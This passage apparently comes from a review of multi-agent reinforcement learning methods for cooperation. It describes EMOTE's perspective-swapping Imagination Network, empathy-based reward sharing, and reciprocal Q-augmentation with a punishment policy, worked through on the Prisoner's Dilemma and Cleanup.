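EMOTE gets a comparable scale by using the agent's own values. Suppose agent 1 collects green pellets and agent 2 collects red ones. A neural network called the Imagination Network alters agent 2's observation so that agent 1, seeing the altered version, would choose the action agent 2 took. In this example, it would swap the colours. Agent 1 then applies its own value function to the altered observation to estimate what the situation is worth to agent 2. Training also penalises unnecessary changes,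 so a person can compare the original and altered observations and see what the agent treated as equivalent.

EMOTE therefore allows for different goals, which a self-referenced reward model does not. But it assumes that other agents follow fixed policies and that the learner can access their observations and actions. In the social dilemmas here, all agents change their policies as they learn.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, agents also take one another's perspective, but they use it to decide how much of their reward to give away. Mohamed and colleagues' method does not transfer rewards between agents. They propose combining it with inverse reinforcement learning, so that an agent starts by assuming others share its values and corrects that assumption as it watches them.

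### Swapping places in two-player games

Also in October 2026, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested a similar idea in two-player games. Agent i learns a value Q_i for each pair of actions from its own reward, and a second model predicts how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then adds the value it would get if the two swapped places:

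$$\tilde Q_i(s, x, y) = Q_i(s, x, y) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat y, x)$$

Here x is the agent's own action, y is its partner's, and ŷ is the predicted response. Suppose α = 1 in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. If the partner is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent cooperates in both cases, just as it would if it could add the partner's true reward.

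The agents also cooperated when one had different payoffs, such as 7 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. Morri and colleagues argue that the two agents need only rank the outcomes in the same order. This requirement is weaker than having the same rewards, but it still rules out partners with different preferences.

An agent that always follows this rule is easy to exploit. Against an ordinary PPO learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 0.7 while its partner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of the added term to train a second policy that tries to make the partner worse off. The agent temporarily switches to this policy when the partner's actions have hurt it too much compared with what it expected from a cooperator. With this threat, the pair averaged 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners.

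The punishment was less useful in a small version of Cleanup. Pairs of PPO learners scored 14, pairs with a switching agent 16 and pairs with an agent that always cooperated 18, but the results varied too much across five runs to rank them. Morri and colleagues state that their method needs no access to the partner's policy, although their formula for training the agent's own policy includes the partner's action probabilities. Like Mohamed and colleagues' agents, theirs observe the partner's actions and the full state of the game.
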